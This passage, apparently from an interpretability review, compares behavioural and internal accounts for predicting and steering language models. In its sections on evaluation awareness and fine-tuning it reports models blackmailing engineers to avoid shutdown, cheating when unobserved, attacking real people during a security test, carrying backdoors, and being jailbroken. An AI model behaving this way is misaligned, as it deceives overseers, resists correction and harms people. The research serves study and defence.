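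Philosophers have also proposed unification, explaining many observations with the same few principles. An account of how a model recalls all fifty state capitals is more informative than fifty separate accounts, and it has many more chances to fail. However, Méloux and colleagues note that people have a psychological need for a single coherent story, so a unified account may satisfy us more than the evidence justifies. Scope, the range of cases an account covers, is easier to check. The account with both x and y has one more variable than its rivals, but it also works when b = 0.

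Two explanations may still do equally well on every criterion. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability may sometimes produce equivalent explanations like these. In practice this would do no harm, because either explanation would work equally well for prediction and control. The left-first and right-first accounts, however, are equivalent only while b = 1. Someone who knows that b will never be 0 can use either, and anyone else needs the account with both variables.

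## Which level best predicts what a model will do on new inputs?

The choice between the left-first and right-first accounts matters only to someone who wants to know what the network does when b = 0. Users of language models constantly need to know what a model will do on untested inputs, because people keep typing things that nobody has tried before. Developers can run a model on a sample of inputs and assume that it will do much the same on the rest. To predict more than that, they need a description that implies what the model will do on inputs outside the sample.

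N-gram rules predict a model's behaviour on new inputs only weakly. Backoff, which picks a rule without using the model's output, matched the model's top token only about half the time. The rules also don't predict whether a model will sort a list correctly or start lying after some new training. Two richer behavioural theories do make predictions about such behaviour.

### Predicting errors from the training task

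In rational analysis, a method from cognitive science, researchers work out what problem a system developed to solve and use that to predict which tasks will be easy or hard for it. For example, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, so they should have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. Experiments show that they do.

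We can apply the same reasoning to language models by asking what they were trained to do, on what data and with what architecture. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression* for models that learn to predict the next word of internet text. They predicted that these models would do worse when the correct answer is improbable, which they showed with GPT-4's trouble counting 29 letters. They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, and that the probability of the input would matter less than the probability of the answer.

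The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

When a task has only one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every other output, and the second shouldn't matter. But a neural network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a model is decoding a message that contains an unusual name. It gives the correct decoding a first factor of 0.9 and a wrong decoding 0.1, but the wrong one is 20 times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying the two factors gives relative scores of 2 for the wrong decoding and 0.9 for the correct one, so the model favors the wrong one. If the wrong decoding were only five times as common, its score would be 0.5, and the model would favor the correct one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should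 look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including sorting, multiplication, acronyms and Pig Latin. For the tasks that use sentences, they took 100 from a news site as the probable set. They replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length to make a second set, and shuffled the words of the second set to make a third. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then a jumble of the same words. These are some of GPT-4's results:

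| Task | What differs | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence by moving each letter 13 places | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The mistakes often look like fluent guesses. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter had moved 13 places in the alphabet, a cipher that internet forums use to hide spoilers. When the letters had moved 12 places, which is no harder but much rarer online, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a list of test words correctly, so poor spelling can't explain this.

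These predictions cover a wide range of tasks and required no access to the models' weights, but they are vague. The theory implies that one case will be harder than another, but we can't use it to predict that accuracy will be 53% instead of 80%, or which sentences a model will get wrong.

### Reasoning models

Models later than GPT-4 get extra training to work through a problem before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

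At first, o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, partly because the tasks had become too easy. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from both the first and the second letters of words (100% and 99.9%), but used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task.

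o1 is two years old, and a current model may make no mistakes at all on puzzles like these. The theory could still be tested on it by counting reasoning tokens or by making the puzzles harder.

A deeper problem is that training now has several aims. McCoy and colleagues say that a full analysis has to consider all of them. They find their results consistent with this, attributing o1's improvement to its training in reasoning and its remaining bias to its training on text. This explanation is reasonable, but nearly any result between no improvement and complete removal of the bias would have fitted it equally well. Predicting a new model's errors would require knowing in advance how much each kind of training affects them.

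Ku and colleagues describe using the method more generally to compare models with an ideal reasoner. An ideal reasoner's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, for instance, but GPT-4's estimates for related events break rules like this in systematic ways that resemble human errors. The ideal is most useful here when it fails to predict the model's behavior, because those failures show what an account at another level has to explain. Keller and Eisenmann think there are many such failures, noting that researchers have been unable to predict a wide range of abilities from a model's objective, data and architecture.

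### Predicting from a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a theory that predicts how an assistant's behaviour will change with training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then adjust it to give good answers in conversations (post-training). According to the theory, pre-training teaches the model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the trained model behaves. The three researchers work at Anthropic and stress that the idea is older than their essay.

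To predict the effect of a training example, a researcher asks what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. The example should make the Assistant more like that character in other situations too. This fits several results that had surprised people:

- Models that learned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a program is more likely than most people to be malicious.
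- The wider change disappeared when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it then shows only a willingness to follow instructions.
- A model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s and most of the 1880s.
- A model trained on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of this.

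An n-gram rule would have predicted none of this, because the training texts and the test prompts have almost no words in common.

Most of these experiments came before the essay, so they show only that the theory fits known results. The theory also makes predictions that could prove wrong. A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions secret could train it either to pretend it doesn't know them or to decline to share them. Marks and colleagues predict that only training it to pretend will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. If both methods had the same effect on its honesty elsewhere, that would be evidence against the theory.

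The theory is harder to test against odd behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself. Few people would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. Similarly, they suggest that the meaningless strings that get models to comply with harmful requests work by exploiting bugs in the model. Both explanations may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and any other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, the theory is little help in predicting where the portrayal will fail. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

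### Reading a model's rule from its attention

Rational analysis and the persona theory both predict a model's behavior from its training, so each gives the same prediction for two models that had the same training. Those models may still behave differently. A description of their internals could in principle tell them apart before anyone sees them fail.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers trained to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One checks only that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. A third, cruder rule checks only the first symbol.

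| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( ) | valid | valid | valid | yes |
| ( | invalid | invalid | valid | yes |
| ) ( | valid | invalid | valid | no |
| ) ( | valid | invalid | invalid | no |

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings. On 1,000 strings where the two rules give different answers, most models fell into clear groups, some following the counting rule and others the nesting rule. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and random seed. So here the training objective, the data and the test scores weren't enough to predict which rule a model would follow.

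Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track nesting. At the final position, such a head attends strongly to positions where more brackets have closed than opened and weakly to the others, or the reverse. They counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. This held separately for two-layer and three-layer models, and the heads provided information that a model's settings alone did not. No one-layer model had such a head or learned nesting.

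The method also worked on 79 models that turned statements into questions. Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one turns "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The two rules give different questions for a sentence like "My dogs that do wait don't move". Models that moved the main auxiliary in such sentences tended to have a head that already attended to it in familiar sentences, where both rules give the same question.

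### Signs that predict without causing

Most of the bracket heads don't carry out the nesting rule, even though their presence indicates that a model follows it. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any pattern in the attention. As one would expect, accuracy on the new strings fell in models with heads that always attend to the places where nesting fails. The more common type of head attends to those places only if the string also ends on one. Models with this type became better at following the nesting rule once the patterns were removed, so these heads had been interfering with it.

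In the question-forming models, ablating the attention heads that predicted behaviour on new sentences made almost no difference to that behaviour. Li and colleagues compare these heads to inherited traits that occur together, such as red hair and tolerance to painkillers. A doctor could use hair colour to predict a patient's tolerance without believing that hair colour affects pain.

A description can therefore predict a model's behavior well while explaining it poorly, and the faithfulness tests used for circuits would have rejected a useful predictor. But the reliability of such a predictor depends on the population of models it was found in. Li and colleagues could establish the correlation because they had hundreds of models and could check what each one did on the new strings. A developer with one large model can't do this. If the predictor is also not a cause of the behavior, there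 is less reason to expect the correlation to hold when the architecture or training data changes.

Forecasts of a single language model's behavior usually start from something that seems to cause that behavior. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues from 2025, in which internal features with a causal role in the model's answers predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one. They also cite *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length to decide where to break lines. The researchers inferred from the attention patterns that certain characters should disrupt the count, and inserting those characters into the text did change the model's line-break predictions. They had forecast a failure that few people would have thought to test for, although it concerns one narrow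 skill.

Forecasts like this can also decide between competing interpretations of the same internals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a signal inside the model might represent a person's gender, or it might represent their profession as a proxy for gender. Both interpretations can hold up when other researchers repeat the analysis. But they predict different behavior on text where the stereotype fails, such as a story about a male nurse, and only one of those predictions can be right.

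Descriptions of single neurons are further from predicting what a model will write. The simulations by Tigges and colleagues predict only when a neuron will be active.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

All the forecasts so far could turn out wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an account of a model's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

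Their models were one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to output the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list proves how accurate it is. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, that takes about 16.8 million runs. For a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and ten-token prompts, it would take about 10⁴⁷, so a practical proof has to cover many inputs at once.

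This is where the mechanism helps. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A proof can therefore sort the lists into groups by a few properties, such as their largest number and their last one, and look for the worst case in each group. The worst case is the one in which the other numbers draw as much attention as they can and do as much damage as they can. If the right answer still has the highest logit, the model must be correct on the whole group. This gives

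accuracy ≥ (lists in groups whose worst case passes) / (all lists)

Grouping by two properties leaves at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 groups to check, but it loosens the bound because the proof has to use the worst case for everything it no longer calculates. Suppose the known mechanism puts the right answer ahead by 3, and four other effects that nobody understands can each change this lead by up to 1 in either direction. If we ran the model on every list, we might find that the four effects nearly always cancel out. A short proof uses only their limits, so it must allow for all four reducing the lead at once. The lead could then be −1, so the proof can't count the group as correct even if the model gets every list in it right.

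Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The bound is therefore also a useful test of an explanation, since a plausible but wrong one would give only a loose bound. The main obstacle, as in the example above, was small, unstructured errors, which accumulate as the proof gets shorter and are far more numerous in a large model.

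The guarantee covers every input in a defined set, so it doesn't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. But somebody has to define the set and the right answers, which is easy for finding the largest number in a list and very hard for giving honest advice. A bound of 95% also doesn't show which 5% of inputs might fail.

### When the model treats a test as a test

Behavioural tests lack this kind of guarantee. If 10,000 independent tests turn up no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean up to 300 failures in a million uses. This bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Safety tests seldom are a random sample, because the situations that matter most are rare or too dangerous to stage.

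Another difficulty is that recent models often recognise a test. This can make the results misleading only if a model's suspicion that it is being tested differs between tests and ordinary use and changes what it does. If the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, the tests would still represent ordinary use fairly well.

A model's behaviour can change a great deal when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. On a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as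 Claude Opus 5.5, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a badly designed scoring system. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the results hold up, the traps make the model look considerably more honest than it would be in ordinary use.

Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent comes across a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was for. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and telling it a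 false purpose for the test made them worse.

The two findings may not conflict. peralice's added line mentions a test, but it also describes the test as being about behaviour, which nearly reveals its purpose. On this reading, a test result depends on what the model takes the test to be about, and the score can make behaviour look better or worse than it is. A developer therefore can't correct the score by assuming that real behaviour is a bit worse.

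Asking the model what it would do is no better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In replays of the incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Developers can also monitor models in real use instead of relying on tests, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring work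 are weakening.

Internals can at least show when a test is suspect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's audits of a later model, Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, the readouts linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices would have differed without this awareness, so the readouts are a reason to doubt the test results but provide little basis for correcting them.

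### Internal accounts have samples too

Unrepresentative tests are also a problem for most accounts of a model's internals, because researchers build these accounts by running the model on chosen inputs and recording what happens. The agreement circuit of 200 neurons came from four sentence patterns, and one mapping for indirect objects failed on names that were not in its training data.

Li and colleagues' bracket models show that the behavior of a model's parts on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to their behavior on new ones, even when the task stays the same. On new strings, a quarter of the heads of the more common type switched to consistently attending to places they were expected to ignore. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher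 who ran the usual ablations on familiar data would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

Some one-layer models had a mechanism that was even harder to detect. They judged the familiar strings correctly but judged the new strings by the first symbol alone. Li and colleagues suspect that this crude rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on. Neither a record of the models' behaviour on familiar strings nor an account of the parts that matter on those strings would have revealed the rule.

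Accounts derived from the weights depend less on which inputs were tested. The tables that Elhage and colleagues derived for one-layer models cover every pair of tokens, and the proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every input list. So far these methods work only for very small models. For a large model, the best way to predict its behaviour is usually still to run it on inputs as similar as possible to the ones of interest, and to use the behavioural theories to judge how far the results will generalise.

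Internals may be most useful for choosing those inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes using internals to generate difficult tests for a particular model, aimed at failures that existing tests miss. In the line-break study, for example, the researchers used attention patterns to guess which characters would cause trouble, then ran the model on those characters to check. A wrong guess would have meant one failed experiment.

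## Which level gives the best means of changing what a model does?

Researchers who discover that certain characters disrupt a model's line count will probably want to fix the fault, and could try at any level. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) are behavioural methods, since a developer can use them without looking inside the model. The other methods in this table act on the model's internals.

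| Method | What it changes | What the developer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | A way to put the wish into words |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights | Examples of good answers |
| Steering vector | The residual stream, while the model runs | Texts with and without the property |
| SAE feature | The stream, along one of the SAE's directions | A trained SAE with accurate labels |
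| Single neuron | Its activation, or the stream along its output vector | A description of the neuron |
| Circuit ablation | The activations of the circuit's parts | A circuit for the behaviour |
| Weight edit | One or a few weight matrices | The fact to replace and a choice of layer |

### Prompts against vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these methods on the task of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions while still following the instructions. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts taken from the labels of public SAE features.

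For each concept, the methods that learn from examples could use 72 texts that contained it and 72 that didn't. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 texts with the concept for less than half a cent. Each method then steered Gemma's answers to ten instructions, and a judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

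score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any of its three parts is zero. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, while a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question scores 0. The score therefore penalizes one kind of side effect. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

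They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in another sense. These are averages over both models:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
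| LoReFT (trains a small change to the activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one vector to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the training texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

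Prompting scored highest, though still less than half the maximum. Its lead was much larger on the bigger model, where it averaged about 1.07, compared with 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model. SAE features and the difference between averages scored about the same on both models, while ReFT-r1 did slightly worse on the bigger one. Prompting relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which improves with size. Both models date from 2024, so prompting may have an even larger lead on current ones.

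With every vector method, the model followed the instruction less well as the strength increased. In the earlier layers, increasing the strength made the concept more prominent at first and then less so.

The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs, because those for the smaller model came from its base version, not the chat version that Wu and colleagues steered. The automatic labels also tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised method, which brought SAEs close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original results. Supervision also requires examples of a concept beforehand, and not needing them was part of what made SAEs attractive.

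Prompting and fine-tuning have weaknesses that AxBench doesn't measure. Users can bypass a prompt with a jailbreak, and further training can undo fine-tuning. A steering vector that the developer adds on every run might be harder for users to bypass, but showing this would require tests in which users try to bypass the steering.

### A good detector can be a poor lever

In AxBench, choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, which supports Joshi and colleagues' warning about probes.

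Backdoored models show the same gap. The simple probes from the first section detected almost perfectly whether a model's hidden trigger was active. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use a detector of this kind to switch the backdoor off. They were concerned about the thousands of altered models that individuals upload to the sharing site Hugging Face, often with the refusal direction removed. A person who downloads one can't easily tell whether somebody has also added a backdoor.

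In tests on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters, steering along a direction built from the same six questions as the earlier probes worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

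Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one correct token, but it can go wrong at any of the hundreds of tokens in an essay. Claims that an intervention leaves a model's abilities intact therefore need some evidence from written answers.

### Using a detector as a safeguard

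A detector is enough for some purposes. For example, if a developer can tell that a prompt has a harmful aim, the system can block the request without changing the model's computation.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAE classifiers to detect harmful intent and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. The classifiers did worse than ordinary linear probes on the model's activations, which performed nearly perfectly. The team had expected SAEs to help, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. They gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because of these results and parallel work.

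*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether SAE classifiers are a useful addition to other classifiers, which is an easier standard than outperforming them. An SAE classifier could be worse than a probe on average and still help by catching cases the probe misses. SAE classifiers did best on some individual datasets, but the researchers found no way of combining them with other classifiers that was consistently better than combining the other classifiers alone. They also used SAEs to look for spurious correlations and badly labelled data, and got similar results with simpler tools.

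Readable features may still have uses despite both results. A person who reads the labels might notice that a classifier relies on the language of the prompt, for example, and remove that feature. A test of how well a sparse classifier generalises without such edits does not measure this benefit.

### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

A neuron's output vector is already in the model, whereas most of the vectors in AxBench had to come from labelled examples or a trained SAE. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context, because the model adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector whenever its gate opens. A researcher can add the same vector at any other time. The sign matters, because promoting "John" with the neuron from the earlier section requires subtracting its output vector.

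Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to find suitable neurons from three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description, and the tokens its output promotes. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, so a developer with good descriptions of neurons can skip the training. How good that performance is depends on the trained method, since the AxBench methods that train a single steering vector scored from 0.03 to 0.54.

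These neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers but are competitive at steering, which is the opposite of how linear probes perform. This is probably because the model's training shaped each neuron's output vector to affect later layers, while a probe's direction only has to separate one set of texts from another.

Side effects are harder to avoid, because one neuron often serves several purposes. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) looked for the neurons that matter most for safety and for helpfulness, and found that the two sets overlap considerably, while those for abilities such as reasoning are distinct. Activating the shared neurons as helpfulness training does made the model less safe, and activating them as safety training does made it less helpful. This may be one reason safety training often makes models somewhat less helpful. It also means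 that finding the right neurons isn't enough for a developer to improve one quality without harming the other.

A circuit of many parts offers finer control. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, intervening on small groups of neurons changed separate steps of the Dallas question, but one of the neurons also changed the answers to most of the other questions.

Ablating a circuit is more limited, since it can only remove a behaviour. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests on attention heads, it also worsened performance on other tasks. A developer must also repeat the search for a circuit for each new behaviour, which takes much longer than trying another prompt.

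### Editing a fact in the wrong place

Developers who want a lasting change could edit the weights. The natural plan is to find where the model stores a fact and edit the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps with editing it.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. They then run the noisy prompt again with the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers restored at one token, and see how much of the probability comes back:

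tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(original) − p(noisy))

If restoring those layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. A high value suggests that those layers carry information about the city.

For the edits they mainly used ROME, which makes a small change to the second matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

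rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

Localisation was a poor guide to editing when Hase and colleagues tested it on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

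Part of the reason could be that ROME works well at almost every layer. Hase and colleagues found that its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the full reason, because tracing also added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained with the three other editing methods they tried, even though the choice of layer explained much less of it.

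"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tested edits with other goals. Knowing where a fact is stored helped no more with erasing or strengthening it than with replacing it. Tracing results were most closely linked to edit success when the task was to make the model give the correct answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost what causal tracing does. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

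A possible explanation is that later layers receive only the sum of what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. If three layers each add 1 to the evidence for "Seattle", an edit that makes another layer add 10 to the evidence for "Paris" will change the answer, even though the first three layers are unchanged. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them happen to. They note that this would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually breaks it.

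Causal tracing therefore shows where information about the city passes through the model on its way to the output, while editing shows where a change can alter the output, which may be nearly anywhere. Researchers often defend a claim about where something is stored by editing that place and watching the behaviour change. If the same edit would have worked in twenty other layers, its success is very weak evidence of where the information is stored.

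Localisation did help to choose which position in the text to edit, but not which layer. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when its edit targets that token. The study covers short English statements of fact, two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and edits to whole MLP layers, so it doesn't show that finer localisation would help as little.

More recent work suggests that finer accounts might do better. Shone and Dunlap find that models recall facts along several paths. If so, removing one path leaves the others in place, while a strong new signal can override all of them. With an account that listed all the paths, a developer could work out what it would take to remove a fact rather than only override it.

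### A weight edit that was really steering

A widely circulated blog post from autumn 2026 described how GPT-6 Astra made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small public model, better at mathematics without any training, by writing a short program that changed some of Qwen's weights. The post presented this as a sign that AI models will soon optimise the weights of other networks by reasoning about them.

ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering. The algebra is simple. Suppose we change a weight matrix W to W + a bᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input n, the output becomes

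(W + a bᵀ) n = W n + (b · n) a

The new output is the old output plus a multiple of the fixed direction a, and b determines the size of that multiple for each input. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount for every input. ROME's edits also have this form, which helps explain how they can change the answer about one subject and leave most others unchanged.

The prompt had mentioned that the small model might be getting stuck in loops, and Astra confirmed this by reading some of the model's outputs. Astra then wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, used them to build a direction for looping, and applied this direction to the weights at selected places. ZhiW improved on the result by training the vector that sets how strongly the direction is applied. ZhiW also found that the texts Astra had written gave a much better direction than the model's own outputs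 did.

Here, the behavioural observation that the model repeats itself was enough to build the right contrast, and nobody had to work out how it falls into a loop. But the method relies on the fault being easy to describe and to write examples of. A tendency to deceive people would be much harder to isolate with a few dozen short texts.

### One vector, four behaviours

Steering usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the concepts a model uses correspond to directions in its activation space. The hypothesis implies that a longer vector represents more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both implications in ordinary language models.

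In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. At each strength, the vector produces only the task assigned to that strength. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for a third task unrelated to both.

An example with three neurons shows how the first result could arise. Suppose the vector has strength s, and later neurons contribute ReLU(s − 1), −2 ReLU(s − 2) and ReLU(s − 3) to some behaviour.

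| Strength s | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

The behaviour appears at a strength of 2 and disappears at 3. Three more neurons with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 could produce a different behaviour at a strength of 4 and nothing at 2. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons that gradient descent can use to find a vector like Hewitt's.

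One objection is that because Hewitt searched for these vectors, they may have little in common with the directions the model uses when nobody intervenes, just as the parasite features in an earlier section connected things that are separate in the model. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives are no more natural, since an average of activations is also an odd object. Hewitt adds that anyone who disagrees should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes these cases.

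For claims about how a model represents things, I think the objection has some force... 

and Hewitt does accept that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. For control it matters less. ReFT-r1, the best vector method in AxBench, also finds its vector by gradient descent, so developers who want the strongest steering will be using vectors of the kind Hewitt studied. They can't assume that a vector that was harmless at one strength will be harmless at twice that strength, or that two vectors they tested separately will be safe together. With ten vectors at five strengths each, there are already 1,125 combinations of two to check.

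### Training that carried over and training that did not

Fine-tuning has its own problem with reach. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude and other models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional scenarios that gave them the opportunity. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe attempts to train this out of Claude. These are results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

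| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The obvious first attempt, training on examples of an AI turning down temptations much like those in the tests, barely helped. Examples that included good reasons worked far better. The advice data did as well as the largest set with one twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though the AI in those conversations has no tools and faces no temptation.

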